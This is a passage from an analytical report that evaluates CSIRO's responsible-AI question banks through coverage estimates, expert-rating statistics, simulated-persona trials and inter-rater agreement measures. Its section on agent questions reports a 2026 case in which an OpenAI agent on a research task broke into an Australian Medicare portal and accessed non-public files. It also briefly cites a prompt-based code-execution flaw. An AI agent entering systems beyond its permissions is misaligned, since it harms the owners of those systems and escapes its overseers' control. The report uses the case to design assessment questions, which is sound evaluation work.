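The early versions of the inclusivity bank allow a rough estimate of what its writers missed. The team merged 128 hand-written questions and 230 from GPT-4o into a set of 264. If merging only removed matches between the two sets, the number of matches was

*m* = 128 + 230 − 264 = 94.

The hand-written set therefore contained 41% of the generated questions. If it also contained 41% of all the questions worth asking, the ecologists' method for counting fish, called capture–recapture, gives

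*N* = (128 × 230) / 94 ≈ 313.

About 49 questions would then be missing from both sets. The calculation is only an illustration, because Shams and colleagues did not design the two sets for this purpose. If its assumptions held, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 25 questions either way. The assumptions make a much bigger difference, as the invented figures in the last three rows show:

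| Assumption | Matches between the sets | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The sets are independent, and merging was perfect | 94 | 313 |
| The shared guidelines doubled the number of matches | 94, instead of 47 | 626 |
| Forty of the generated questions repeated other generated ones | 54 | 450 |
| The merge missed 20 matches | 114 | 258 |

The most serious problem, in the second row, is that the team and GPT-4o worked from the same guidelines, which led to the same subjects appearing in both sets. If this multiplied the number of matches by *k*, the true total is *k* × 313.

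A subject that the guidelines omit would probably appear in neither set, so the formula can't account for it. For example, the guidelines didn't treat fairness as a separate subject, and the team later had to add 15 questions on bias and fairness from the RAI Question Bank. This suggests that 313 is too low, at least for subjects that the guidelines only partly cover.

Missed duplicates make the estimate too high, as the last row shows, and the merge did miss some. But correcting for 20 missed duplicates would lower the estimate by only 55, while strong dependence between the sets could double it.

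### Comparing the RAI bank with a list of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a good outside list for checking a question bank's coverage. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Version 4 came out in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories, so anyone who reports coverage of the repository should name the version.

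The repository is fairly independent of the RAI Question Bank. Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that classify risks and excluded those about how organisations assess risks, the subject of most of the bank's sources. They also excluded documents in languages other than English, so both projects may have missed some of the same problems.

The next table roughly matches the 24 subdomains to the categories and example questions in Lee and colleagues' paper. The other questions in the bank might fill some of the gaps.

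| Domain | Clear match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance | Toxic content | |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses | | |
| Misinformation | | False information | Loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors | | | Mass influence and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud |
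| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human control over decisions | Overreliance | |
| Society and environment | Environmental harm | Inequality and worse jobs; governance failure | Concentrated power; devalued human work; competitive races |
| System safety and limitations | Unreliability; lack of transparency | Multi-agent risks | AI with conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; AI welfare |

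Eight of the 24 subdomains have a clear match, so coverage is 33%. If partial matches count in full, coverage rises to 14 subdomains, or 58%. The frameworks in the repository cover 8 subdomains on average and 20 at most, so the bank is about average on clear matches alone and above average when partial matches are included.

Some subdomains contain many more risks than others. Weighted coverage allows for this:

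*C* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if a question addresses subdomain *i* and 0 if none does, and *wᵢ* is that subdomain's weight. An edition of the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives each subdomain's share of the risks as of March 2025. With these shares as weights, coverage is about 38% counting only clear matches and 63% when partial matches are included. The weights change the result by 5 percentage points, while counting partial matches changes it by 25.

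These weights have the same weakness as the question counts, since they measure how often people have written about a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in only 7% of the frameworks, but that may just be because such systems are new.

The most worrying gap is probably the domain of malicious actors, which no question in the bank covers. A company that sells a chatbot needs questions about fraud and cyberattacks. The housing office needs them less, and it does not need a question about competition between AI developers. An assessor can reasonably remove items that are not needed from the list before measuring coverage, but should do so without having seen the bank. Otherwise they may decide that whatever the bank lacks is irrelevant.

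The repository also has a gap, since none of its 24 subdomains is about people's ability to challenge a decision. It lists risks, and an appeal is a safeguard. Deleting all four contestability questions would therefore not lower the bank's coverage of the repository.

In the repository, 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, whereas the RAI bank's published example records all have tags for the early stages, up to design.

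### Grading matches

Under yes-or-no matching, one vague question counts as much as five precise ones. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) instead scores requirements in UNICEF's guidance on AI and children from 1 (a tiny gap) to 5 (a huge one) on evidence, causal mechanism, governance and indicators, then averages the four scores.

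The four separate scores are more useful than their average. A requirement with clear evidence and a clear mechanism but no governance or indicators would score 1, 1, 5 and 5, for an average of 3. A requirement that scores 3 on all four would have the same average, but it needs work in every area, while the first needs someone in charge and a way to measure progress. The ranking of requirements also depends on how the scores are weighted. When Meng replaced the equal weights with random ones, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.56, where 1 means the same order. A bank's developers could use such grades to find weak spots, but shouldn't rely on them to decide which of two gaps to fill first.

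### Testing the banks against incidents

The inclusivity team has already listed incidents that would suit its own bank. In *AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) examined all 551 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of July 2023, and the first 310 of 575 in AIAAIC, a similar database. They used a decision tree to judge whether each incident was related to diversity and inclusion. They first checked whether the incident affected people, then whether the record mentioned a characteristic such as race or age, or contained signs of unfairness.

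The researchers classed 189 of the 551 incidents in the first database (34%) and 144 of the 310 in the second (46%) as related. Another 80 in the first and 50 in the second didn't have enough information. The paper's abstract gives the share as almost half, which fits only the second database. The classification also involves a lot of judgement. A second researcher independently checked the first 100 incidents, and the two disagreed on 26 before discussing them.

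Race was the most common characteristic in both databases, with 78 and 62 incidents. Gender was involved in 60 and 36, age in 24 and 40, and socio-economic status in 20 and 26. Lee and colleagues give gender, race, age and geography as examples of what the RAI bank's bias questions cover, but they don't mention socio-economic status. An editor should check whether the bank has a question on it, since it may be the most important characteristic for a housing office.

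A fuller test would check, for each of the 333 related incidents, whether a truthful answer to any question in the bank would have revealed the problem beforehand. Neither CSIRO team reports such a test. In one incident, Google's Perspective API, which scores online text for toxicity, seemed to give higher scores to phrases about certain groups. The inclusivity bank has a question about how a system's output might affect different demographic groups, and a team that had tested this properly would have found the bias.

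The choice of incidents would affect the result, just as the choice of risks does. One record describes thousands of disputes over an algorithm that rated teachers in New York. Shams and colleagues classed this record as needing more information because the disputes might not have involved discrimination. A test on diversity would therefore exclude it, although it is well suited to testing questions about appeals.

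Incident counts also don't reflect how much harm each incident did. A study of 8,061 malfunctions in robotic surgery, 144 of which ended in death, counts as one incident, and so does a beauty contest in which the AI judge chose mostly white winners. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker classifies reports by risk domain and severity, which would make it possible to give the surgery study more weight.

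### Thirteen questions for AI agents

These incidents date from 2023 or earlier, before most organisations used AI agents. Lee and colleagues chose 13 questions for agents, two of which have no source framework. A case from 2026 is a useful test of these questions.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also describes delays inside the government.

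| Agent questions | Subject | What they leave open in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Assessing and treating risks | Whether the assessment includes harm to other people's systems |
| 4 to 6 | Keeping logs, and sharing them "when required" | Whether the owner of a breached system gets them, and how soon |
| 7 to 9 | Understandable output and documented limitations | Whether the agent stays within its limits |
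| 10 and 11 | Controlling what goes into and comes out of the model | What the agent does on outside websites |
| 12 and 13 | Registering the agent's tools and models and checking their origin | Systems that aren't part of the agent, such as a portal it visits |

A developer could truthfully answer yes to all 13 questions and still have an agent that breaks into a government website. Logging, which some of the questions cover, would help investigators after the break-in. The two questions without a source are about the agent's own supply chain, so they wouldn't help much in this case.

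Part of the problem is the selection of questions. The investor assessment that Lee and colleagues drew from the bank has a question about reporting serious incidents to people outside the company, and the bank's section on human oversight covers stopping a system safely. The 13 agent questions don't explicitly cover either subject, so an assessor who used only those questions would miss both.

The bank's usual view of security is also the wrong way round for this case. Its questions on access control are about protecting an organisation's own data from outsiders. An agent can be the outsider. Four more questions would deal with this more directly:

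- Which outside systems may the agent enter, and what stops it from entering others? The evidence would be a list of permissions and a test in which the controls blocked the agent.
- What does the agent do when information it needs is behind an access restriction? The developer should have test logs that show this.
- How quickly can someone stop the agent in the middle of a task? A timed drill would settle it.
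- If the agent enters a system without permission, who tells the owner, and within how many hours? The evidence would be a written procedure with a named person.

Good questions are easy to write after an incident, so a fair test of these four would use other cases. These could come from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which recently added 277 reports and now covers agents and groups of agents. One report describes a flaw in a program called GPT Academic that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer by tricking the model with text. Question 11, which is partly about hostile inputs, fits this case well. Another report describes how users of a tool called Lunary could get around the limits on what they were allowed to do. The main bank's questions on access control fit that case better than any of the 13 agent questions.

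The Medicare case also raises the problem of whom to interview. The portal's operators did not build, buy or use the agent, so an assessor would have had no reason to contact them. Yet they might have been the only people able to say how the portal would respond to the agent.

### Questions for general-purpose models

Most agents run on a model from another company, so Lee and colleagues list eight questions that an agent's developer can ask the model's provider. The questions cover risk assessment, outside experts, data quality, copyrighted training data, technical specifications, instructions, environmental impact and testing. The list also names documents the provider should disclose, such as a testing report or a summary of the training data, which makes it much harder to answer yes without evidence than in most of the bank.

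The eight questions are mainly based on the EU AI Act and have some of the same gaps as the agent list. None is specifically about dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or about whether the provider will tell customers when a model has misbehaved elsewhere. So a developer could receive all the documents on the list and still learn about a breach like the one in Australia from the news.

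Newer government questionnaires have begun to cover generative AI and agents. The Home Office's has four questions specifically on generative AI, and a recent edition of the New South Wales framework covers agents. Four is very few for systems that can write code, browse the web and send messages, although the general questions also apply to them.

Newer risk frameworks offer material for more questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added nine of them in December 2025. One, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Questions on misuse and loss of control would fill some of the clearest gaps in the RAI bank. Another covers AI agents that do scientific work and separates risks by whether the user intended harm. An assessor of a research agent should also ask about harmless requests, since the breach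 in Australia happened during a health research task.

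## Trials with experts, project teams and simulated users

An editor can measure a question bank's coverage without a trial, but needs one to find out whether the questions work. Experts can rate the questions, project teams can answer them, or a language model can simulate the people who would answer them. CSIRO tested the RAI Question Bank with real project teams and the inclusivity question bank with simulated practitioners.

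### Expert ratings and the content validity ratio

The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise experts' opinions in 1975, when US civil rights law was pushing employers to show that their hiring tests were relevant to the job. Each member of a panel rates each question as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of *N* experts call a question essential, its content validity ratio is

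CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the question essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 experts do, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on the size of the panel, because a few people can easily agree by luck. The usual cut-off is the lowest ratio that would occur at most 5% of the time if every expert tossed a coin. Ten coins produce eight or more heads in 56 of 1,024 possible sequences, or 5.5%, so a question with 8 votes just fails. They produce nine or more heads in only 11 sequences, or 1.1%, so a question with 9 votes passes. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated exact cut-offs for panels of 5 to 40 experts, including these:

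| Experts | "Essential" votes needed | Lowest passing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 |

A ratio of 0.6 therefore passes with 15 experts but not with 10. Inviting an eleventh expert also helps, since 9 votes are still enough.

Lawshe's own table, which textbooks have reprinted, has a cut-off of 0.62 for ten experts, so 8 votes fall just short there too. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) gives 0.52 for the same test, so 8 votes would pass. According to Ayre and Scally, the values differ because Wilson and colleagues approximated whole-number votes with a smooth curve and didn't correct for the mismatch. The exact table avoids this problem, and there is no good reason to approximate now that any computer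 can do the exact calculation.

Neither CSIRO team reports a content validity ratio for its bank. The inclusivity bank's three authors reviewed every question that GPT-4o wrote, but three people are too few for this test. Even a unanimous vote would fail, because three people deciding by coin flip would all approve a question one time in eight. The authors were also judging their own bank. An outside expert spending half a minute per question could have rated all 253 in just over two hours.

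The method would need changes to suit a question bank, though, because Lawshe designed it for tests that everyone takes in full, whereas an assessor picks questions from a bank. The inclusivity bank's question about policies on biometric data is vital for police face recognition but pointless for a program that summarises meetings. Experts thinking about AI in general could reasonably call it useful but not essential, and the rule would then delete it. It would be better if they rated each question for several kinds of system and the bank kept any question rated essential for at least one.

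The choice of experts also affects which questions pass. Suppose a panel has five engineers and five people who represent housing applicants. If all five representatives but only two engineers call a question about appeals essential, its ratio is 0.4 and it fails.

A pass is also fairly weak evidence when the bank is large. With 13 experts, a question needs 10 votes to pass. If the experts voted by coin toss, each question would have a 4.6% chance of passing, so about 12 of 253 would pass. Experts don't vote at random, but they may well approve of anything that sounds responsible. Rating the existing questions also can't show which ones are missing, so panel members should have space to write their own.

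### Interviews with eight research projects

In January and February 2023, Lee and colleagues tried the first version of the RAI Question Bank on eight early-stage research projects at a national research organisation, presumably CSIRO itself. One project was developing a design tool for AI, and another was using AI to discover drugs. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and involved an assessor, one or two observers, and one to four people from the project.

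The assessors recorded each risk in a register, with its description, causes and related interview questions. They found high privacy, reliability and transparency risks in some projects, and low contestability risks in most.

The contestability risks may really be low, since a drug discovery project that has barely started makes no decisions that the public could appeal. But the bank also had only four questions on contestability. A housing or welfare project would have tested them much better.

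Interviewees found the questions useful for identifying risks, and the interviews prompted some new concerns. They also complained that there were too many questions and that some weren't relevant to their project. In response, Lee and colleagues made changes to the bank, including the tags for project stages, and ran a second round of more detailed interviews. The complaints are probably the trial's most reliable result, because people have little reason to invent them when colleagues ask for feedback.

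Each interview in the trial covered three to five questions per principle, or 8% to 14% of the bank's 293 questions. If the assessors chose mostly the same ones each time, they may never have asked most of the questions in the first round. The sampling was also uneven, because five questions is more than the bank had on contestability but only 7% of its 71 on wellbeing. The first round also can't have tested the 22 questions from ISO/IEC 42001, which the team added later.

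### What the interviews couldn't show

The trial had no comparison group, so the question bank may have added a lot or very little. A project team would probably think of some new risks just by spending an hour and a half with a sensible colleague discussing what could go wrong. Lee and colleagues note that the interview questions came "primarily" from the bank, so some of the risks may have emerged from other questions.

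Nobody counted the risks that the interviews missed, either. A register with ten risks, for example, could cover nearly all of a project's risks or only a quarter of them. The projects were too new for anyone to know, but the team could have checked a year or two later whether the register included the problems that had appeared.

A quicker test would use an invented project with known problems. Suppose researchers write a file about a housing system, hide 20 problems in it, and recruit 20 assessors. Half use the bank and half use a blank sheet of paper, and both groups have the same time limit. If the bank's users find 14 problems on average and the others find 9, the bank helps. The developers could then add or improve questions about the problems that the bank's users most often missed.

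The assessors in the trial came from the team that made the bank. This matters because whoever wrote a confusing question knows what it was supposed to mean and can rephrase it on the spot. Even the entry that packs at least six questions into one would probably do little harm if its author conducted the interview, but a risk officer at another company would have only the printed wording. The people interviewed may also have been polite, since they seem to have worked for the same organisation.

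Lee and colleagues describe a second case study, of a prototype chatbot that answers questions about AI risk. It ran on ChatGPT and used information from several hundred AI incidents. Lee's team met its developers to discuss how it could select questions from the bank to suit each user. The developers pointed out that the bank had no metrics for the risks it identified. The case study consisted of a design meeting and a demonstration, and nobody used the chatbot to assess a real system.

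The chatbot project could have produced better evidence by testing the bank against real incidents, since its developers had already collected and analysed hundreds of them.

### The 28 companies

In CSIRO's framework for investors, Lee and colleagues describe interviews with 28 companies, using five to ten questions in each, and the selection of 42 questions from the bank for the framework's detailed assessment. They don't report that the companies answered those 42, though readers could easily assume that 28 companies tested the bank. The interviews would have produced 140 to 280 answers, compared with 1,176 if every company had answered all 42 questions.

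The interviews were still worth doing because companies outside CSIRO have customers, deadlines and shareholders, which early research projects mostly lack. That makes them a better guide to what an investor can expect to learn. But it remains unclear whether the 42 questions help investors distinguish companies that manage AI well from those that only describe it well. A study could test this by having investors rate the same companies with and without the questions, then comparing both sets of ratings with the findings of a proper audit.

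### Seventy invented practitioners

The inclusivity bank's trial had no human respondents. Shams and colleagues first had GPT-4o list jobs in AI, and it produced 25. They removed those they couldn't find in real workplaces, such as "AI fairness specialist", and kept 14, including data engineer, project manager and AI policy advisor.

GPT-4o then invented five people for each job, 70 in all. Each persona had a name, age, gender, race, level of seniority, employer and personality. The team wrote five prompts, which GPT-4o answered as each persona in turn:

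- Which questions are relevant to your role, and why?
- Which are relevant to your organisation's field?
- How useful is the bank for creating inclusive AI?
- Does it help to educate people about diversity and inclusion?
- Would you add, remove or change any questions?

This produced 350 answers. The team checked them for relevance and coherence, and the first author looked for patterns, which the others reviewed. As a result, the team reworded seven of the bank's questions, just under 3% of the total.

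The answers to the first prompt are the most informative because they include numbers. Shams and colleagues report how many questions in each pillar were relevant to each job. Adding up the 14 jobs gives these totals:

| Pillar | Questions in the bank | Relevant questions, all jobs | Relevant per question in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 57 | 189 | 3.3 |
| Data | 53 | 111 | 2.1 |
| Process | 92 | 127 | 1.4 |
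| System | 23 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Governance | 28 | 108 | 3.9 |

The team emphasises the questions about humans, which it describes as the most relevant for 10 of the 14 jobs. Its figures support this for only nine jobs, including one tie. The humans pillar has twice as many questions as governance, which gives the personas more to choose from. Dividing each pillar's total by its number of questions puts governance ahead of humans.

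No question in the system pillar was identified as relevant to eight of the 14 jobs, including machine learning engineer. Shams and colleagues suggest that these jobs may be more concerned with the broader effects of AI than with its inner workings, and conclude that guidelines on systems need expanding. But machine learning engineers work on those inner workings. One of the published system questions is about whether the team evaluates and adjusts its bias mitigation during model training, which a real engineer is unlikely to consider irrelevant. GPT-4o probably overlooked it. If so, the result shows a fault in the simulated engineers and provides little evidence about the question bank.

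The prompts about usefulness produced a list of ten benefits, including structure, fairness and support for compliance. The team reports no persona who found the bank too long, although it has 253 questions and the real teams complained about its length. The prompt about education is also leading, and language models tend to agree with the person asking.

Shams and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these answers that the bank has been "highly effective in educating and raising awareness". The answers came from simulated users, so they don't show whether the bank teaches people anything. The team could test the claim by giving real practitioners a short quiz on inclusive design before and after they use the bank.

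### One model on every side

GPT-4o helped to write the bank, generated the 70 personas who reviewed it and wrote their reviews, so a single gap in the model's coverage could affect every stage. For example, if the model doesn't account for housing applicants who share a phone with relatives and can't receive private messages, it won't write a question about them. It is also unlikely to generate a designer who has met such an applicant, and none of the personas will suggest adding the question. They would then appear to agree that nothing is missing.

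The same applies to wording. A model will probably interpret a sentence it generated correctly, since the phrasing is typical of its output, but this is weak evidence that a busy project manager would understand it.

For the same reason, 70 personas provide much less information than 70 people. If the average correlation between any two respondents' answers is *r*, then *N* respondents are worth roughly

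*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, the 70 personas are worth about nine independent respondents, and with *r* = 0.5 they are worth about two. The true correlation is unknown, but answers from one model to the same prompts are likely to have a lot in common. More personas would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

The personas also omit the people whom an inclusivity bank is meant to protect. All 14 jobs belong to people who build, manage or advise on AI systems, and no persona represents a job applicant, patient or tenant. The team lists personal characteristics including race, gender and age, but not disability. It presents its results by job and field, so a reader can't tell whether personas of different races or ages gave different answers. Any such differences might still reflect the model's stereotypes.

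Shams and colleagues list the lack of real-world testing as a threat to the study's validity, and concede that simulated feedback may not capture the complexity of real projects. They also warn that a software engineer and a policymaker may interpret the same question differently. They plan trials in health care, finance, education and recruitment. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they treat the simulated study as confirming the bank's relevance and effectiveness.

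Their case for simulation is mainly that recruiting people is slow and expensive, while a model can review a draft in minutes, and the team can then fix the wording and try again. This is a good argument for using simulation early. If GPT-4o misreads a question, some people probably will too, which is a good reason to change it before taking up a busy engineer's time with an interview. But a question that the model understands may still confuse people, so passing a simulated trial is only a weak reason to keep it.

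To support its use of simulated users, the inclusivity team cites one study that simulated users to evaluate answers to a series of questions and another that simulated the different ways people phrase a search. Neither study was about invented professionals. The search study compared its simulated queries with real ones, but the inclusivity team made no such comparison, so there is no way to tell how far its personas resemble practitioners.

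### How well simulated respondents match people

In a 2025 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues, real people found GPT-4o's survey statements less clear after it had revised them using simulated feedback. The statements were about politics, so the result may not carry over to AI practitioners, but it shows that rewording after simulated feedback isn't always an improvement. Nobody has reported whether people find the inclusivity bank's seven reworded questions clearer.

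Simulated respondents also lack most of the motives that distort real answers. For example, a manager who admits that nobody tested a hiring system for bias may lose a bonus or delay a launch. A trial with personas is therefore unlikely to reveal which questions tempt people to answer yes falsely. Asking models to review the questions directly doesn't seem to solve this, since Roberts and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-4 was especially likely to miss social desirability bias. Newer models may play an engineer more convincingly than GPT-4o did, but a convincing answer can still differ from what engineers would say.

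The inclusivity team could check its personas quite cheaply by putting the same prompts to three real people in each of the 14 jobs, 42 in all. It could then compare which questions the people and the personas chose as relevant, and which wording problems they found. If real machine learning engineers chose several system questions, the team would know not to trust the zero. Even if the match were poor, the team would have 42 human reviews of its bank.

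Some of the team have recruited practitioners before. Two of the bank's three authors and a colleague surveyed people who work in AI and machine learning about how they understand and apply diversity and inclusion (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025, in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*). The survey covered the respondents' own practice and didn't test the bank, but similar practitioners could have reviewed some of the questions.

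There is no sign yet of a human trial. CSIRO's February 2026 record for the version in AI and Ethics describes the 25 sample questions and the five pillars but doesn't mention any testing with people. The bank also still has 253 questions, which is weak evidence that the testing has involved only the personas, since practitioners would probably have led the team to add or delete a few.

### More than 2,400 cases in New South Wales

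Data61's largest test covered the New South Wales AI Assessment Framework, which uses rules and scores to assign a risk level. CSIRO reports running the framework's logic on more than 2,400 uses of AI. Twenty of these were reference cases with known risk levels of high, medium or low. The reference cases came from real government uses in the state, examples in the EU AI Act, and incident databases.

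The reference cases, which CSIRO calls a "control group", are closer to an answer key. A control group would be cases that officials assessed without the new framework, for example with the old one. According to the article, the results matched expectations and the logic consistently identified high-risk cases.

Agreement with an answer key shows that the rules do what their designers intended. This is worth checking in a system with hundreds of questions and several layers of logic, where one misplaced condition could cause a dangerous use to be rated harmless. But agreement doesn't show that the expected ratings were right. If the designers wrongly believed that ranking housing applicants was low-risk, a framework that rated it low-risk would pass the test.

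The reference cases also weren't fully independent of the rules. CSIRO's diagram lists the EU AI Act and incident databases among the framework's sources, and some of the reference cases came from the same sources. A rule based on an example in the Act should match that example. A harder test would use cases the designers had never seen, rated by people who didn't know the rules.

Twenty cases is a small number in any event. Suppose that all 20 ratings were correct and that the cases were a random sample. The highest error rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

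1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The framework could therefore be wrong about one use in seven, or more than 330 of the 2,400. If seven of the 20 cases were high-risk, the same calculation gives 35% for that group, so the framework could miss a third of high-risk uses and still get all seven right. The reference cases were presumably chosen because their risk was fairly clear, and errors are probably more common among borderline cases.

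The other 2,380 or so cases can't make up for this unless somebody knows what their ratings should have been, but they are useful for finding contradictions and strange combinations of answers. The framework begins with 16 yes-or-no questions, which allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. 2,400 cases can include at most 3.7% of these, though many of the combinations would never occur in practice.

CSIRO's article doesn't give the number of correct ratings, list the cases or explain who decided the expected levels. It also doesn't report false alarms, without which success at identifying high-risk cases is hard to interpret. A framework that rated every use as high-risk would find all the dangerous ones, and it would also send every spelling checker to a review committee. A small table that compared expected and actual levels for the 20 cases would answer most of these questions:

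| Expected level | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Correct | Partly missed | Missed |
| Medium | False alarm | Correct | Partly missed |
| Low | Serious false alarm | False alarm | Correct |

The errors in the top right are the most dangerous, because an agency might launch a harmful system with little review. Those in the bottom left mainly waste time, although officials who see too many of them may start to adjust their answers to avoid a high rating.

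CSIRO separately tested the form's usability with specialists and non-technical staff from government agencies, and reports that the new structure was clearer and less tiring. The article doesn't give the number of participants or explain how the team measured clarity and fatigue. It also doesn't report whether participants described their systems correctly, which matters more than whether they found the form clear.

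## Whether different assessors reach the same answers

If two assessors examine the housing office's ranking system and give different answers, the office's result depends partly on which assessor it gets. CSIRO's trials of its two banks don't show how often this happens, because each interview with a research project had a single assessor and only simulated respondents answered the inclusivity bank.

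### Correcting for chance

Suppose two assessors separately answer the same 50 yes-or-no questions about the ranking system:

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| First assessor: no | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The two assessors agree on 38 of the 50 questions, or 0.76. They would often agree even if neither had looked at the system, because the first says yes to 74% of the questions and the second to 70%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.518 of the questions and no to 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078, so they would agree on 0.596 by chance.

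Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Many researchers would call 0.41 "moderate", using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a more general measure of agreement, recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.70 for scores of safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can launch or complies with a rule.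 The two housing assessors' agreement of 0.41 is below all of these thresholds.

Their kappa is also imprecise. With 50 questions, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.29, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.70. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 430 pairs of answers, for example 43 questions on each of ten systems, and more if errors in the answers about the same system are correlated.

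The same 76% agreement can also occur with a much lower kappa. If both assessors said yes to 38 questions and disagreed on the other 12, with each saying yes to six of them, kappa would be −0.14 and they would never have agreed on a failure. A bank full of questions that begin "Do you ensure" could easily produce this pattern.

But kappa can also be low when assessors agree on most answers. If both assessors say yes to 46 questions, both say no to one and split on three, they agree 94% of the time, yet kappa is only 0.37. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with experts' ratings of 37 requirements that a software tool had written. The experts gave almost all of them 4 or 5 out of 5. With so little variation, a chance-corrected figure can be low even though the experts often agree.

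Kappa doesn't show whether one assessor is stricter, either. If the first assessor had said yes and the second no in all 12 disagreements in the original table, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.44. The office would score 84% with the first assessor and 60% with the second. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore also publish the whole table, which has only four numbers.

### Scales, larger teams and total scores

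Many assessments don't meet the conditions for either Cohen's kappa or Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's kappa is meant for two assessors who both answer every question using unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more assessors, as long as every question gets the same number of answers.

On an ordered scale, a difference of one level should count for less than a difference of three, and weighted kappa allows for this. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18, were one level apart on 11, and were further apart on one. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights, where a one-level difference on this scale counts as a third of the largest possible disagreement, and 0.73 with quadratic weights, where it counts as a ninth. Comparing kappa between studies therefore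 requires knowing which weights each one used.

The assessors in that study disagreed mostly about safeguards that were described in the documents but not proven by any file. For example, a project's documentation might mention scanning for security weaknesses when nothing in its software required the scan. The assessors gave unclear cases the lower score. The housing office would present the same difficulty if its manual required caseworkers to check the rankings but nobody recorded the checks.

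Krippendorff's alpha suits larger and less regular teams. It compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Alpha works with any number of assessors, with missing answers, and with categories, ordered scales or measurements. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it because 16 volunteers worked in changing pairs to score how developers and others report on AI's social impacts. On 390 items that two volunteers scored separately, the scores were identical 85.4% of the time. Alpha was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for those released afterwards.

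Agreement is also harder to measure with a question bank because assessors choose their own questions. If two people each picked 30 of the RAI Question Bank's 245 questions at random, they would have only about four in common. Real assessors don't pick at random, but they could still agree on every shared question and write quite different reports. Alpha can handle missing answers, but it can use only the questions that at least two people answered. A study of a question bank should therefore measure agreement on the choice of questions as well as on the answers.

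For total scores, the right measure is usually an intraclass correlation. It should be the version for absolute agreement, which counts it as disagreement when one assessor gives consistently higher scores. An ordinary correlation ignores such differences. Even the right version can be too reassuring when a score determines a category. Suppose two officials use the Canadian tool to score three systems:

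| System | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room booking | 20% (Level I) | 30% (Level II) |
| Grant applications | 45% (Level II) | 55% (Level III) |
| Emergency housing | 70% (Level III) | 80% (Level IV) |

The officials' scores have an ordinary correlation of 1. Their intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.93, because scores differ far more between systems than between officials. But the officials disagree on the level of every system, and the level determines the safeguards, so for a tool like this, agreement on the level matters more than on the score.

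### Agreement, stability and internal consistency

Researchers use "reliability" to mean three things. The first is agreement between assessors. The second is stability over time, which is whether the same assessor gives the same answers again when the system hasn't changed. The third is internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different questions are related, for example whether organisations that say yes to one privacy question tend to say yes to the others.

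The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's except the name. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

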